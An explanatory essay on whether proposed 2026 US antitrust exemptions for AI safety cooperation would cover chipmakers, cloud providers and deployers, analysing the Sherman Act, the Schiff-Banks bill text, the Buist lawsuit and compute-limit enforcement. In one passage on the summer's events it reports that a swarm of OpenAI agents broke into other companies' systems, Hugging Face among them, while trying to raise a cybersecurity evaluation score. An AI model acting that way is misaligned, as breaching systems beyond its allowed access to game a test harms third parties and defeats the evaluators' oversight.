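# Should antitrust exemptions for AI safety cover chipmakers, cloud providers and deployers?

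## The companies behind a frontier AI model and the antitrust rules they face

Antitrust law bars competing companies from agreeing not to compete, and bars a dominant company from keeping its position by shutting out rivals. An antitrust exemption is a statute under which specified conduct does not violate that law. Congress has passed exemptions for farm cooperatives and ocean shipping lines, among others, and in 2026 it received bills that would let AI companies cooperate on safety without breaking antitrust law. Supporters want rivals to be able to test each other's models, warn each other of dangerous incidents and, in the most contested case, slow AI development together.

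Most of the public argument concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They depend on suppliers, the companies that sell them chips, chipmaking equipment or cloud computing. Much of what they make reaches the public through deployers, companies that offer products or services built on an AI model, often one that another company trained. Whether an exemption should also protect suppliers and deployers depends partly on how these firms are connected and partly on the antitrust rules they already face.

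### From the lithography machine to the chatbot

The work behind a frontier model such as Anthropic's Claude begins years before training, with ASML, a Dutch company that builds lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon. Only ASML sells the machines that print with extreme ultraviolet light, which are needed to make the most advanced AI chips. Its most important customer is the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), a foundry, which makes chips to other companies' designs. Nicholas Felstead's *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026) cites descriptions of ASML's position as a "near-total monopoly" and of TSMC's hold on advanced semiconductors as a "near monopoly".

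An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips that sit beside the processor in one package and feed it data fast enough. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of this memory. Most of the processors come from design companies that own no factories. Nvidia is the largest of these, and AMD sells a competing line. Google and Amazon also design chips, mainly for their own data centers. Anthropic uses hardware from Nvidia, Google and Amazon.

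Anthropic rents most of those chips from cloud providers. These providers sell developers compute, the computing power used to train or run AI models, which the industry measures in operations or chip-hours. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's share prospectus, put Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, about six times the $131 billion the company had on hand.

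Some people use Anthropic's models directly, and others use them through another company's product. Almazora (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands*, described one example, the software that financial advisers use. A company that builds Claude into that software is a deployer.

| Level | Main firms | How concentrated |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML | One seller of extreme ultraviolet machines |
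| Chip fabrication | TSMC, with Samsung and Intel well behind | Near monopoly in the most advanced chips |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Three sellers |
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom; Google and Amazon for their own use | One clear leader |
| Cloud computing | Amazon, Microsoft, Google; also Oracle and CoreWeave | Three firms with more than half of worldwide sales |
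| Frontier developers | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI, Meta | A handful |
| Deployers | Thousands of firms, the developers themselves among them | Dispersed |

Exact market shares depend on how the market is defined. Google's chips have a much smaller share of a market for chips sold to outsiders than of a market for all AI computing power in use, and lawyers in antitrust cases often dispute that definition first. Felstead also notes that the research organization RAND has found features of a natural monopoly in the market for the underlying models, while other analysts dispute that the industry is troublingly concentrated.

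Some companies operate at several levels of the table. Google designs chips, sells cloud computing, trains the Gemini models and puts them into its own search engine and office software. Amazon and Microsoft also sell cloud computing, design chips and train models, though OpenAI and Anthropic are better known for the most capable ones. Investment also links the levels. According to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-OpenAI Trial Previews How Antitrust Will Steer AI's Future*, Microsoft had invested roughly $13 billion in OpenAI and Amazon had committed up to $8 billion to Anthropic, and each investor was also the developer's main cloud partner. Developers are also moving up the supply chain. OpenAI and the chip company Broadcom announced a plan for custom hardware in June 2026, according to a newsletter from the law firm Cravath (2026).

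When Anthropic signs a contract with Google for computing power, it is dealing with both a supplier and one of its closest competitors, and antitrust law treats those two relationships very differently.

### What the Sherman Act forbids

The main American antitrust statute is the Sherman Act of 1890. Section 1 prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". It requires an agreement between at least two independent parties, so a company that decides by itself to delay a model does not violate it. Section 2 prohibits monopolization and requires no agreement. Having a monopoly is legal, but a company violates section 2 if it gains or keeps monopoly power through conduct that excludes rivals, rather than through a better product or luck. Section 2 is therefore the relevant provision for ASML, TSMC or Nvidia when they act alone, and Felstead mentions a reported Justice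 Department investigation of Nvidia for monopolistic practices.

How section 1 treats an agreement depends heavily on the relationship between the parties. A horizontal agreement is between competitors at the same level of the supply chain, and a vertical agreement is between a supplier and its customer. Consider a compute limit, which caps the computing power a developer may use for one model or in one period. The agreement would be horizontal if Anthropic and OpenAI promised each other to observe the cap, and vertical if a cloud provider that trains no models of its own wrote the same cap into its contract with Anthropic. Google sells cloud computing and also develops models that compete with Anthropic's, so if it were the provider, a judge would have to decide whether the cap concerns Google's role as a supplier or as a competitor.

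Courts apply one of two tests to agreements between companies. The per se rule makes some agreements illegal whatever their purpose or effect, such as those between competitors to fix prices, rig bids, divide up customers or jointly cut output. Nearly all other agreements, including almost every vertical one, fall under the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. The plaintiff has to show substantial harm, usually in a defined market. The defendant can answer with a benefit to competition, such as a better product, and the plaintiff can reply that a less restrictive arrangement would have produced the same benefit. Plaintiffs lose most rule-of-reason cases, so the choice of test often decides the outcome.

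The antitrust risk of a joint pause in AI development depends on how the companies arrange it. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) examines a scheme proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, who stop work on similar models. Everyone resumes once the model meets defined safety thresholds. If each company decides for itself whether to stop, there is no agreement and little legal risk. If each signs a separate contract with a common auditor who triggers the pauses, the arrangement is easier to defend than a pact, though one company's failed test still holds back another company's product. A formal mutual commitment looks like a plain restriction of output and risks falling under the per se rule.

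Felstead argues that the same features that would make a pause hold, namely commitment, notification, verification and penalties for defection, would also prove to a court that an agreement exists. Other joint safety work carries much less antitrust risk. In 2025, for example, OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's publicly released models, which did not require either company to sell less or build more slowly.

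Vertical claims have reached the courts in this industry. ChatGPT users sued Microsoft, alleging that it had undermined OpenAI by forcing the company to use only Microsoft's cloud. A federal judge in California dismissed the proposed class's antitrust claim in September 2026, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*.

### Who can sue, and what an exemption changes

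The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) both enforce federal antitrust law, and the Justice Department can prosecute the most clear-cut cartels as crimes. State attorneys general can sue under federal law and their own states' antitrust laws. So can private parties who have lost money, and if they win, they collect treble damages (three times the proven loss) plus legal fees. Each member of a conspiracy is liable for the whole sum and cannot make the others contribute. A cloud provider that joined an unlawful pact among four developers could in principle have to pay the full damages caused by all five companies.

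A friendly administration therefore offers only partial protection, because a federal promise not to prosecute does not bind a state attorney general or a class of subscribers. A company's general counsel also has to consider the prospect of years of litigation, even if the company might well win. Felstead argues that this prospect deters cooperation even where the law would allow it.

Only a statute can close off those suits, and existing statutes differ in how much protection they give. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees that qualifying joint ventures are judged under the rule of reason and can limit damages to the actual loss. It leaves them open to suit, and it expressly excludes agreements that restrict output, so it would not protect a pause. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 provides a full antitrust exemption, but only for companies exchanging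 information about cyber threats for cybersecurity purposes. Felstead proposes amending the first act to cover output restrictions that demonstrably reduce risk, under a transparent and time-limited process, and extending the second to risks from frontier models.

Companies covered by an antitrust exemption can lose its protection by including one that is not covered. In *National Broiler Marketing Association v. United States* (1978), a group of chicken producers claimed the exemption for farm cooperatives. The Supreme Court held that the whole association was unprotected because some of its members were not farmers under the statute. Courts might read an AI statute more generously. But if Congress exempted only developers, and they included a chipmaker in their agreement, the chipmaker would be exposed to antitrust liability and the developers might be too.

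### Why a safety motive is a weak defense

The same year, the Court decided *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, which bears on the whole subject. The society's code of ethics barred competitive bidding. Members could discuss fees with a client only after the client had chosen them. The society argued that the ban protected public safety because bidding would push engineers toward cheap and careless work, and badly designed bridges and buildings would collapse.

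The Court did not examine whether competition among engineers was in fact dangerous. It called the argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided that competition serves the public, in safety as well as price. Under the rule of reason, a defendant can show that an agreement helps competition, but cannot argue that competition itself is harmful. The Court added that an industry that believes it is a special case should take its argument to Congress. Under this reasoning, AI developers who say that racing each other is too dangerous are making the same argument as the engineers, though the stakes are larger.

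This leaves more room than the quotation suggests, at least for modest forms of cooperation. Companies that jointly develop a test for dangerous behavior can say that it gives customers a better product and better information, which are ordinary benefits to competition. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law gives developers more freedom for collective safety work than talk of a waiver implies. Cooperation is hardest to defend when the restraint is itself the safety measure, as with a pause or a compute limit. Felstead allows that a court might be more lenient toward monitored pauses, since the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who are not party to any transaction. But a cautious lawyer would not base a company's plans on that possibility.

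Antitrust specialists also disagree about this. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collected anonymous answers from a panel of experts on whether a coordinated slowdown needs special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought agency guidance would be useful. Several trusted the rule of reason to distinguish real safety work from collusion. One objected, citing *Professional Engineers*, that agencies have neither the authority nor the expertise to weigh safety gains against lost competition, and that accepting one goal other than competition would invite many more. The published selection of answers gives no head count, and the Chamber is a business lobby, so the paper is better evidence of what experts argue than of how many hold each view.

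### How the exemption became a live dispute

In 2000 the Justice Department and the FTC issued the *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors*, which companies could consult when planning joint projects. The guidelines described "safety zones" for projects that the agencies would normally leave alone, such as those whose participants together held no more than a fifth of the market. The agencies withdrew the document as outdated in December 2024. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and now the FTC's chair, dissented. The withdrawal deprived companies of guidance, but AI developers lost less than it may seem, because the largest would have had trouble fitting under the one-fifth ceiling and the zones never covered agreements that are illegal per se.

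In February 2026 the two agencies opened a joint public inquiry into new guidance on collaborations, and several respondents asked for protection for safety work among AI developers. Felstead (2025) had already argued in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust scrutiny could deter even clearly beneficial cooperation.

Events over the summer made the question more urgent. In June, Anthropic's policy arm, the Anthropic Institute, wrote that the company would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Then a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems, including those of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam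 Altman, as saying afterward that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive formally proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026): placing outside evaluators inside every frontier developer, coordinating developers in democratic countries on safety standards and the speed of progress, and seeking an agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. Amodei wrote that the second would need government support because some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging". He asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favorably the same day. Altman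 then said that OpenAI saw no need to wait for an exemption or legislation. A day later, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

Four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on September 18 in the federal court for the Northern District of California. The plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic* want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. They allege a horizontal agreement to improve competing products more slowly, which would make a subscription worth less. Stan (2026) reported in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that they seek treble damages and an injunction, and that they rely on no leaked documents or confidential witnesses. They say the companies made the deal in public, with Amodei's essay as the offer and the replies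 as acceptance. They present the request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew the risk, and Altman's refusal to wait for one as proof of intent. They do not allege that the safety concerns are fake, and they hardly need to, because the Supreme Court rejected public safety as a justification for restraining competition in *Professional Engineers*.

The plaintiffs still have a lot to prove. Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), a complaint must allege facts that make an actual agreement plausible, and praising a rival's essay falls well short of promising to train more slowly. Lehane's statement helps them more, although the weeks of joint work could have been only shared testing. They also have to show that a slowdown happened and harmed them. Asking Congress for a law is protected conduct, even when competitors do it together, and the plaintiffs say they are not challenging that.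 Huamani and Stan wrote within two days of the filing, and their reports describe only allegations, with no response from the companies in court and no ruling.

President Trump rejected the calls for regulation. On September 15 Ferguson, speaking personally, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He reasoned that regulation shields incumbents by raising the cost of entry, and that an exemption would then let them coordinate, as *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reported. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. In October the administration dismissed the companies' request as an attempt to protect their business from competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid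 'Moat-Digging'*. Critics of corporate concentration reached a similar conclusion, and *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request a ruse.

Ferguson's objection is strong against a broad exemption for the largest companies, but weaker against a narrow one for sharing test results, which gives an incumbent little protection from new entrants. The objection also doesn't rule out a third option, a law that orders developers to slow down. Felstead points out that a company obeying a binding legal mandate is not conspiring, so most of the antitrust problem would disappear. By November Anthropic's chief executive was putting more weight on such legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a statute with five elements, including mandatory risk assessments, audits and speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves.

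Throughout the autumn, the dispute was about developers. In his second step, Amodei called on frontier AI companies to coordinate, the Chamber asked its experts about "competing AI firms", and the *Buist* plaintiffs sued four companies over the models they sell. One of the four, Google, also designs the chips and runs the cloud that one of its co-defendants depends on.

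## Whom the 2026 exemption bills would protect

On July 23, 2026, seven weeks before Amodei asked for a waiver covering safety conversations, four members of Congress introduced companion bills that would go further. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* would let companies share information about certain AI dangers and also agree to hold AI systems back because of them. Senators Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced the Senate bill, S. 5105. Representatives Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, and George Whitesides, a California Democrat, introduced the House bill, H.R. 9914.

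The sponsors presented the bill mainly as a defense against distillation, in which someone sends a model huge numbers of prompts and trains a cheaper copy on the answers. Their one-page summary, the Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), cites Anthropic's discovery that Chinese labs had used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* reports testimony by Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, that antitrust concerns had kept the Forum's members from even discussing how to counter distillation. The members of this American safety body include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The article comes from people who advised the sponsors' offices through the Law Reform Institute,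 which supports the bill, so it is a better guide to the bill's purpose than to its weaknesses.

The operative text would protect a much wider group than developers, although these accounts nearly always describe the beneficiaries as developers. The one-page summary refers to "AI developers", and the article adds only that smaller developers would qualify as well as large ones.

### Almost any private company

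Section 3 of the bill protects certain acts by "2 or more non-Federal entities". It takes that term's definition from the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, at 6 U.S.C. § 1501 (2023). A non-Federal entity is any private entity, any non-federal government agency, or any state, tribal or local government. A private entity is any person or private group, including partnerships, trusts, cooperatives, corporations and other commercial or nonprofit bodies, along with their officers, employees and agents. Both definitions exclude foreign powers, a term from surveillance law that covers mainly foreign governments, the organizations they direct and control, and terrorist groups.

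Nvidia, Micron, Amazon and CoreWeave all appear to qualify, as does a hospital chain that runs a patient chatbot on Claude. The definition contains no nationality requirement, so ASML, TSMC, SK Hynix and Samsung appear to qualify too. Taiwan's government owns a minority stake in TSMC, but that falls well short of direction and control. A cloud company that a foreign state owns and runs would be less certain to qualify. A private Chinese developer would also meet the definition unless Beijing directs and controls it, even though the bill is aimed at Chinese labs.

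The text does not require any party to an agreement to be a developer. Nvidia and AMD could rely on the exemption for an agreement between themselves, and so could three cloud providers whose agreement included no developer. The exemption also covers vertical agreements, such as one between Nvidia and a single customer, but not a supplier that acts alone.

A judge would have little reason to limit "any private entity" to certain types of company. Courts interpret antitrust exemptions narrowly when the language is doubtful, but this phrase leaves little doubt. The drafters also could have listed types of company in the coverage clause, as they did elsewhere in the bill, where one of the risks covered is a loss of control by a "developer, deployer, owner, operator, user, evaluator, auditor" or government authority.

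The bill also defines "assistance" to include "software, hardware, data, personnel, and other resources", which covers the hardware that chipmakers and cloud providers can contribute. A cloud provider that lends processors to two developers for a joint safety test is therefore providing assistance within the meaning of the bill.

The borrowed definitions come from the 2015 act, which Congress extended in February only through the end of September 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive. If that act has lapsed when Congress passes an AI exemption, the new law would take its central term from an expired law. A court could still look up the definition, but the drafters could avoid the problem by copying it into the bill.

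### Coverage by company and coverage by act

Congress can limit an exemption by type of company or by type of act. The exemption for farm cooperatives is limited by company, which is how the chicken producers in *National Broiler* lost theirs. Felstead built the 2025 proposal around collaboration between frontier labs, which also starts from the type of company. The Schiff-Banks bill is limited by act. Anyone may use it, but only to share or delay, and only to address one of six "covered artificial intelligence security risks":

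- theft, distillation or weaponization of AI by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, or by entities they control, in a way that significantly threatens national security
- substantial help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- a substantial loss of people's ability to oversee or shut down an AI system
- AI that improves itself in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the above
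- vulnerability to unauthorized access, where the access would create such a risk or benefit one of the four countries

Coverage by act solves the *National Broiler* problem, since developers do not endanger their own protection by bringing in a chipmaker. It also suits how information about attacks is spread across the industry. Meserole testified that what companies need to know about distillation is "distributed amongst a wide array of industry actors". Coverage by act should also go out of date more slowly than a list of company types. One of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's experts warned that technology could soon make any statutory exemption obsolete, and a statute written in 2026 for "developers" would have to deal with OpenAI's plans for its own chips.

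The drawback is that no company is excluded because of its market power, so a near-monopolist such as ASML would receive the same protection as a ten-person startup. Protection depends almost entirely on why the companies acted, which a court would have to decide afterward. Another of the Chamber's experts recalled a long history of industry groups setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. If the exemption were defined by company instead, a firm would at least know in advance whether it qualified.

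### Sharing and delaying

The bill protects two acts under separate conditions. Section 3(a)(1), the sharing clause, lets companies provide or exchange information or assistance relating to a covered risk if they act in good faith and solely to deal with that risk. Under this clause, a cloud provider could warn a competitor that someone was renting chips under stolen identities, and a deployer could send a developer records of suspicious requests.

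Section 3(a)(2), the delay clause, lets companies coordinate or enter into agreements to reduce a covered risk by "delaying or otherwise limiting the release, deployment, use, development, training, testing, or evaluation" of AI. They must first send the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division a written notice describing the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. They do not need the department's approval, and the bill sets no waiting period, so a restriction could begin on the day the notice arrives.

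The department must also withhold the notice from the public, and may use it only in connection with the injunctions that the bill authorizes. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, by contrast, the government publishes notices of joint ventures in the Federal Register. A developer whose cloud provider reduced its allocation might therefore never see the notice explaining the reduction.

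*Just Security* gives examples of what the delay clause is meant to allow. If several American companies are about to release comparable models, they might all give only trusted partners access for a while, because a Chinese lab needs to distill only one of the models. Or they might jointly give the government more than 30 days to examine their models before release. In both cases the companies restrain their own products, but the clause covers restrictions on the training or use of "artificial intelligence", whoever owns it. If Amazon and Microsoft agreed to write the same compute limit into every customer's contract, they would be restricting the training of AI, including training by developers that never agreed to the limit.

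### The gap in the boycott ban

Under section 3(d)(1), the sharing clause does not permit price-fixing, dividing up a market, monopolizing, boycotting or exchanging price and cost information. No matching sentence limits the delay clause. The 2015 act, on which the sponsors modeled the bill, applies a similar ban to everything it permits. Latta had already confined the ban to sharing in a June version, so the difference is unlikely to be a slip in the July drafting.

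In ordinary customer screening, a seller checks who a customer is and what the purchase is for. Under the sharing clause, two cloud providers could tell each other about a suspicious customer, and each could then decide for itself whether to drop the account. If they agreed to drop it together, the ban on boycotting would apply, and they would have to rely on the delay clause for protection.

The harder case is a joint refusal to supply compute. Suppose Nvidia, AMD and the three largest cloud providers agree not to sell more than a set amount of compute to any developer that has not joined a given safety agreement. Without an exemption, a plaintiff would call this a group boycott, an agreement among firms not to deal with another firm. The bill supports two readings of what would happen next.

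Under the broader reading, the exemption protects the sellers once they have given notice, provided they can prove their purpose. The delay clause covers agreements that limit training, and withholding chips is an effective way to limit someone else's training. The exemption applies to "any provision of the antitrust laws", which includes the rules on boycotts. Courts also generally presume that Congress acted deliberately when it attached a condition to one clause and omitted it from the next.

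The list of activities in the delay clause supports the narrower reading. It includes release, training, testing and other things that companies do with AI, but not selling chips. "Otherwise limiting" follows "delaying", which suggests companies holding back their own systems. The drafters may have added the ban to the sharing clause because "information or assistance" is so open-ended, and thought that the delay clause did not need it because it has its own notice requirement. The sponsors' public statements also favor this reading. Their one-page summary lists boycotts and monopolization under "What Stays Illegal", with no exception for delays, and a description carried by Capitol Releases refers to "preserving existing antitrust protections" against monopolization.

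The broader reading fits the bill's text better, but the narrower one is closer to what the sponsors told the public. Many judges give a sponsor's summary little weight when the text is clear, but they might not find this text clear. Courts traditionally interpret exemptions narrowly, which would then count against the sellers. A chipmaker's lawyer could not safely rely on a missing sentence to advise joining such a refusal, and the developer that was refused could not be confident of winning either.

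### What a supplier would have to prove

The exemption is an affirmative defense, so the company being sued must raise it and, under section 3(c), show that it more likely than not acted in good faith and for the exclusive purpose that the bill allows. Courts rarely decide such a defense at the start of a case, because it depends on facts outside the complaint. The exemption would improve a cloud provider's chances of winning a lawsuit over a compute limit, but the provider could still expect to hand over internal messages about prices, capacity and customers before a judge ruled on the exemption.

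Although the bill requires an "exclusive purpose," it allows an "insubstantial part" of an action to serve other purposes. A compute limit that also set a minimum price per chip-hour would probably not qualify, since the price term is a separate part of the agreement with a commercial aim. A limit without a price term might qualify even if the provider happened to profit from it.

Some suppliers could prove their purpose more easily than others. A cloud provider that trains no models loses sales when it limits a customer, which is good evidence that it was not acting for money. That evidence is weaker during a chip shortage, when the provider can rent the same processors to another customer. Google would have the hardest case, because when it withholds compute from Anthropic, it denies that compute to a competitor of Gemini.

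Under the bill, protection depends on each company's own actions, which suggests that a developer with the required purpose would keep its protection even if a supplier in the same agreement lost it. But the exemption covers acts by "2 or more" entities with that purpose. In an agreement between one developer and one cloud provider, only one such entity would remain if the provider lacked that purpose, and the bill does not make clear whether the developer would still be protected.

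Section 3(b) also requires any company that receives information or assistance to use it for a covered security purpose and to have "reasonable internal controls" to limit other uses. If OpenAI described an unreleased model while warning Google's cloud security team about an attack, Google would have to keep that description from the people who build Gemini and those who sell cloud contracts. Likewise, a developer that borrowed chips for a joint safety test would need controls to keep its engineers from training a commercial product on them. The bill leaves the meaning of "reasonable" to the courts.

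Under section 4, the Attorney General can ask a court to stop conduct that violates the antitrust laws. The exemption does not protect the companies if they fail to prove their defense, or if the Attorney General shows that their actions are "reasonably likely to result in an overall increase" in covered risks, however good their intentions. The second condition could matter when cloud providers refuse to supply compute, because a developer cut off by American clouds might move its training to a foreign provider with weaker security, where its model would be easier to steal.

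Only the Attorney General can use that second ground. A developer that lost its supply could sue for damages, but it could not defeat a proven defense by showing that the refusal made the world less safe. Even the Attorney General could not defeat the defense by showing that the harm to competition outweighed the gain in safety. The bill replaces the usual weighing of competitive effects with a test of purpose and, in government cases, a test of risk.

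A successful defense would protect a supplier under federal antitrust law and, for the most part, under state antitrust law. The 2015 definition includes state law only where it is consistent with federal law, and the new bill treats the two as consistent unless they conflict. The bill provides no defense against other claims, so a cloud provider that cut a customer's allocation under a protected agreement could still be sued for breach of contract. Nor would the bill bind foreign competition authorities.

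### Latta's June amendment

Latta had offered an earlier version on June 18 in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), which would have added the exemption to a larger bill. That version used the same definitions of who is covered and what counts as assistance, so suppliers and deployers appeared to be covered there too. Over the next five weeks, Congress's drafters changed what companies could agree to and who could stop them.

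| | Latta amendment, June 18 | Schiff-Banks bill, July 23 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Any non-Federal entity | Any non-Federal entity |
| What companies may do about delays | Exchange information or assistance to coordinate strategies | Coordinate or enter into agreements |
| Who receives advance notice | Attorney General and FTC | Head of the Antitrust Division |
| Where the ban on boycotts and monopolizing applies | Sharing clause only | Sharing clause only |
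| Who may seek an injunction under the bill | Attorney General or FTC | Attorney General |
| What defeats the exemption | Failure to prove the defense, or an agency finding of bad faith or unreasonable anticompetitive acts | Failure to prove the defense or, in an injunction case, proof that covered risks would rise |

The June wording left it unclear whether the exemption covered commitments between companies. Two cloud providers could have discussed a common compute limit, but if they had promised to observe it, a plaintiff could have argued that the promise was not an exchange of "information or assistance". The words "enter into agreements" in the July bill remove that argument.

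The amendment was tougher on companies that used safety as a pretext. They would have lost the exemption if the Justice Department or the FTC determined that they were "unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts". Because the clause applied beyond injunction cases, such a finding might also have exposed them to private suits for damages. Suppliers would have had reason to worry that an agency could change its mind and end their protection. But the clause would also have given regulators a direct way to respond to a joint refusal to sell compute, and the July bill has no equivalent.

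### The defense bill and the committees

Senators also tried to attach an exemption to the annual defense policy bill, which Congress treats as must-pass legislation. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that they had secured a narrow version for AI companies earlier in the year, before further negotiations. The effort had not produced a law by September 17, when the report appeared.

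The same legislation was attracting proposals that would constrain suppliers. In July, the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026) circulated a report that a package of Senate amendments would include the AI Overwatch Act, the MATCH Act and the Chip Security Act, all intended to restrict China's access to AI chips or the equipment for making them. Banks led the push for those measures with Elizabeth Warren. The measures directly targeted chipmakers, which the exemption bill covers without mentioning them.

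Both exemption bills went to the Judiciary committees on the day they were introduced. Policy Soup's *Establish the applicability of antitrust laws to the sharing of artificial intelligence* (2026) lists no later action on the Senate bill, and FastDemocracy's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) listed none on the House bill as of late August. In mid-November the Chamber of Commerce was still asking its experts whether such a law was needed. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will have to be reintroduced.

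The bill has support outside the AI labs. The sponsors' press release, *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026), lists seven more House cosponsors from both parties and endorsements from Google, several AI safety groups and Health-ISAC, which shares security information among health organizations. Health-ISAC's president, Denise Anderson, said the benefits would "extend far beyond AI tech companies". Google, which designs its own AI chips, is the only endorser that could be counted as a chipmaker.

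Amodei's September essay made an exemption politically harder to pass. Law360 reported that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. At a Senate Judiciary Committee hearing on September 15, Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, called the companies' position "just lunacy", according to a Politico report reposted by Mark (2026) in *Smackdown for AI companies seeking ‘antitrust exemption’*. Hawley objected to exempting "a small group of three or four of them". Both senators sit on the committee that has the Schiff-Banks bill, which sets no upper limit on the number of eligible companies.

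## What safety measures need from chipmakers and cloud providers

AI developers don't need their suppliers for much of the safety work they have proposed. Several forms of cooperation that Felstead listed in 2025, such as testing each other's models and reporting accidents, require nothing from Nvidia or Amazon. Pooling compute for safety tests requires a supplier, but a single cloud provider can rent chips to a group of developers under an ordinary contract. Suppliers matter most for a compute limit, because each developer would gain by breaking it while the others complied.

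The argument for including suppliers in a compute limit has five steps:

1. Training a frontier model takes a large number of specialized chips.
2. Few companies sell those chips or rent them out on that scale.
3. These companies can count the compute they supply, and they can withhold it.
4. Developers cannot check each other's use of compute.
5. A limit that nobody can check or enforce will not last, so a compute limit needs suppliers.

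Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* for regulating AI through the companies that run data centers, because computing hardware is easier to detect, count and deny to someone than other inputs to AI development, and few companies supply it. They also assume that more compute means more danger, but figures from Anthropic weakened that assumption in December 2026.

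### A training run of 10²⁶ operations

California's AI safety law, SB 53, counts a model as a frontier model if its training uses more than 10²⁶ operations. Suppose a developer plans a run of that size on chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100. Chips spend much of a training run waiting for data, so assume that each reaches 40 percent of full speed, or 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. The run then takes 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours. To finish in 90 days, the developer needs about 32,000 chips running day and night. At $2 per chip-hour, renting them costs about $139 million.

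The company that sold the chips would know the size of the order, the buyer and the delivery dates, but not what the chips were doing. The same 32,000 chips could complete four such runs in a year, or none. If the buyer was a cloud provider, the chip seller might not know which developer was renting them.

The cloud provider would know more. Heim and colleagues found that providers already collect billing records and basic data on how customers use the hardware. They judged these data probably sufficient to tell a large training run from large-scale inference (running a finished model for its users) and to estimate how much compute the run used. Billing records alone could lead to a large overestimate. At full speed, 69 million chip-hours would yield 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations, two and a half times the true figure, so the provider also needs data on how much of the chips' capacity the run used.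 Without access to the customer's code and data, the provider could not find out what the developer trained the model on or whether anyone had tested it for dangerous abilities.

An outside auditor could learn what the computation was for. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each developer log all its computing jobs and the chip-hours each one used. For research jobs, the log would also name the person responsible and identify the code and datasets. The developer would sort the jobs into those that make AI more capable and those that do not, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, for the auditor to verify. In their illustration, work on capabilities takes about two-thirds of a company's compute in normal times and a fifth during a slowdown. But the auditor would rely on logs that the developer writes. If the developer rented another 5,000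 chips elsewhere and left them out, the auditor might never find out, but the provider that rented them out would have a billing record.

### Objections to the premises

A developer willing to train for a year could finish the same run with about 8,000 chips, and chips two and a half times as fast would cut the 90-day requirement to about 13,000. These are still very large orders that would not be easy to hide from a supplier, and a developer that spends a year training one model will probably fall behind its competitors. Better algorithms are a more serious problem for the first premise, because they reduce the number of operations needed to train a capable model.

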